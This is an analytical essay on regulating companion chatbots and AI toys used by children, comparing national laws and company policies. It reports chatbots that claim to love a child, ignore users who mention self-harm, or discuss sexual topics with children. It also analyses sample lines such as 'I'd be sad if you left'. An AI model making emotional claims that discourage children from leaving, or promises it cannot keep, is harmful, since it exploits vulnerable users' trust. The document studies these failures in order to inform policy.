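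Australia's new Age-Restricted Material Codes apply to companion chatbots. Companies must either stop their chatbots from generating material such as sexually explicit content or check users' ages, and they must provide crisis and mental health information. Companies that ignore a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A 2026 eSafety report found that the companion services Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI had relied mainly on users stating their own age. When users mentioned self-harm, three of the four didn't direct them to support, and two had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. These are serious failures, but fixing them all would not prevent a chatbot from telling a 12-year-old that it loves her.

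China has proposed some of the most detailed rules. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required clear notice that the user was talking to AI, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and an easy way to leave emotional companionship services. It also required a special mode for minors and a guardian's consent before a service could offer them emotional companionship. The final rules may differ, since regulators often revise drafts.

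### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the 2025 versions, models should not confidently claim to have or lack subjective experience, and if pressed, they should acknowledge that people disagree. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should put safety first, encourage support from people offline and set clear expectations. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, so anyone building on its models should check the current wording.

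The rule in those 2025 versions conflicts with "I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings", because the second half confidently denies having feelings. The rule suits a sceptical 15-year-old. But telling a 6-year-old "People disagree about whether AI has feelings" may not help her at all, and it could leave her more worried about the toy. The narrower "I don't get lonely while you're gone" would suit her better.

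Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to play a character such as Oscar Wilde, but Claude must step out of the role rather than deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human. Judging sincerity is harder with a child, who may ask "Are you real?" as part of a game and mean it a minute later. Anthropic treats the question of whether Claude has feelings as unresolved. It requires users of its own chatbot app to be adults, but businesses can use its models in products for minors if they add safeguards.

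Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot Gemini through accounts that their parents manage. When it introduced this option in 2025, it advised parents to explain that Gemini isn't human. The robot experiments give some reason to favour having someone the child trusts explain this, but the approach works only if parents read the advice and follow it.

Character.AI went furthest by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. eSafety reports that the company introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. Children who never have these conversations don't need a disclosure to protect them. However, the restriction is only as effective as the age checks, and a teenager who has lost a favourite character may move to a service with fewer rules.

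A company can change its own policy at any time, and a user usually can't sue when a model doesn't follow it. But the company's public statements can create legal risk. States that have sued OpenAI allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it wasn't. A chatbot that says "I promise I'll never hurt you" makes a similar claim on the company's behalf.

### How well the rules fit the evidence

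| Type of rule | What it gives a 6-year-old | What it gives a 16-year-old | General chatbots and toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice that it is AI (EU) | A label, which she can accept and still think it is sad | Something she usually knows | Covers both, unless AI status is obvious |
| Repeated notices (New York, Washington) | Little, because short conversations end first | A reminder, which may hurt if she is distressed | Depends on the state's definition |
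| A ban on claims of emotion (Adam's Law) | Fewer false claims, but no explanation | Less pressure to comfort the chatbot | Covers some general chatbots |
| Content rules and age checks (Australia) | Protection from sexual material | The same, plus crisis support | Applies to many chatbots |
| A ban on the product (California's toy law) | No new toy of this kind to misunderstand | No protection, because the law defines toys by play under 16 | Toys only |

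None of these rules requires a chatbot to tell children what it lacks, although that kind of explanation worked in the Amsterdam robot experiment. Lawmakers have focused mostly on making chatbots say they are machines, which many older children already understand.

Lawmakers have a defensible reason not to make chatbots disclose the capacities they lack. A law requiring chatbots to say they have no feelings would make companies assert something nobody can demonstrate, and American courts are wary of laws that compel speech. Regulators could instead require narrower statements that an operator can check against how its product works, such as that the chatbot doesn't wait for the child or get lonely between conversations. Adam's Law already calls for disclosures that a child is likely to notice and understand, so California's attorney general could suggest such statements in guidance, without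 a new statute.

Banning claims of emotion stops a conversational AI from adding to a child's mistaken beliefs but doesn't correct the ones the child already has. A company needs both the ban and an explanation that corrects those beliefs, especially for children under about eight.

### Should companion chatbots be available to minors at all?

A year before Adam's Law, the California Legislature passed *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it could unintentionally keep minors from using such products altogether, and signed the milder SB 243. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes heavy lobbying by technology groups. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger",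 according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

Supporters of a ban can point out that honest wording doesn't remove the main risks. Teenagers can feel obliged to a companion they know is artificial, and younger children can't judge whether its advice is safe. Companies have also had trouble controlling what their products say. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, justifies the toy ban partly by citing tests in which toys discussed sexual topics in depth.

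Opponents say bans are too broad. A technology trade group warned that AB 1064 would "strongly disincentivize companies to make any chatbot products or services available to minors", according to ArcaMax. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the toy ban denies children technology that could benefit them and discourages investment in better products. Shy children might practise conversation with a chatbot, and children who lose access to a supervised product may switch to one without supervision.

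Enforcing a ban would also require both children and adults to prove their age. Under California's proposed rules, a company could use facial analysis or government identification when an app store's age signal isn't available.

The Australian survey showed that children often have personal conversations with general-purpose chatbots, which both sides can overlook. A ban based on how a chatbot is marketed would miss most of those conversations, but one based on what a chatbot can do might also take away the ones children use for homework.

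The case for a ban is strongest for toys aimed at children under about six. They are the most likely to think the toy has feelings and the least able to use a warning, and they lose little by waiting because an ordinary stuffed toy is also good company. The case is weaker for 15-year-olds, who can understand an explanation and may have a good reason to ask a chatbot something they can't ask at home. For them, limits on claims of attachment and a reliable way to get human help seem a better first step. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports OpenAI's support for Adam's Law. That support suggests that at least one large company thinks it can work within such limits.

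### The five sentences under two laws

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot says each sentence to a 9-year-old, first in California after 1 July 2027 and then in the EU. The answers for California assume the chatbot meets the legal definition of a companion. They are interpretations of the texts, which no court has yet applied to sentences like these.

| Sentence | Adam's Law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
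| 1. "I want to help you." | Probably allowed, because a want isn't clearly an emotion | Allowed once the child knows it is AI |
| 2. "I'd be sad if you left." | Barred as a claim of emotion, and probably as discouraging a break | Allowed under Article 50; the ban on exploiting age applies only if significant harm is likely |
| 3. "I promise I'll never hurt you." | Not on the list, though it could be evidence against the company if harm followed | Not covered by Article 50 |
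| 4. "I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings." | Allowed; the company should add the word "AI" before relying on it as the required notice | Probably enough as notice, if the child hears it at the start |
| 5. "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people." | Allowed but not required | Allowed but not required |

A company that wants one version for both places should remove the second sentence and state clearly at the start of the first conversation that the chatbot is AI. In California, it must also repeat that statement during long conversations. Neither law clearly prevents the company from leaving the promise in, although no company can guarantee that the promise is true and a 9-year-old may well believe it. Consumer protection law may offer a remedy if the promise misleads a family into buying the product, but only after the child has heard it.
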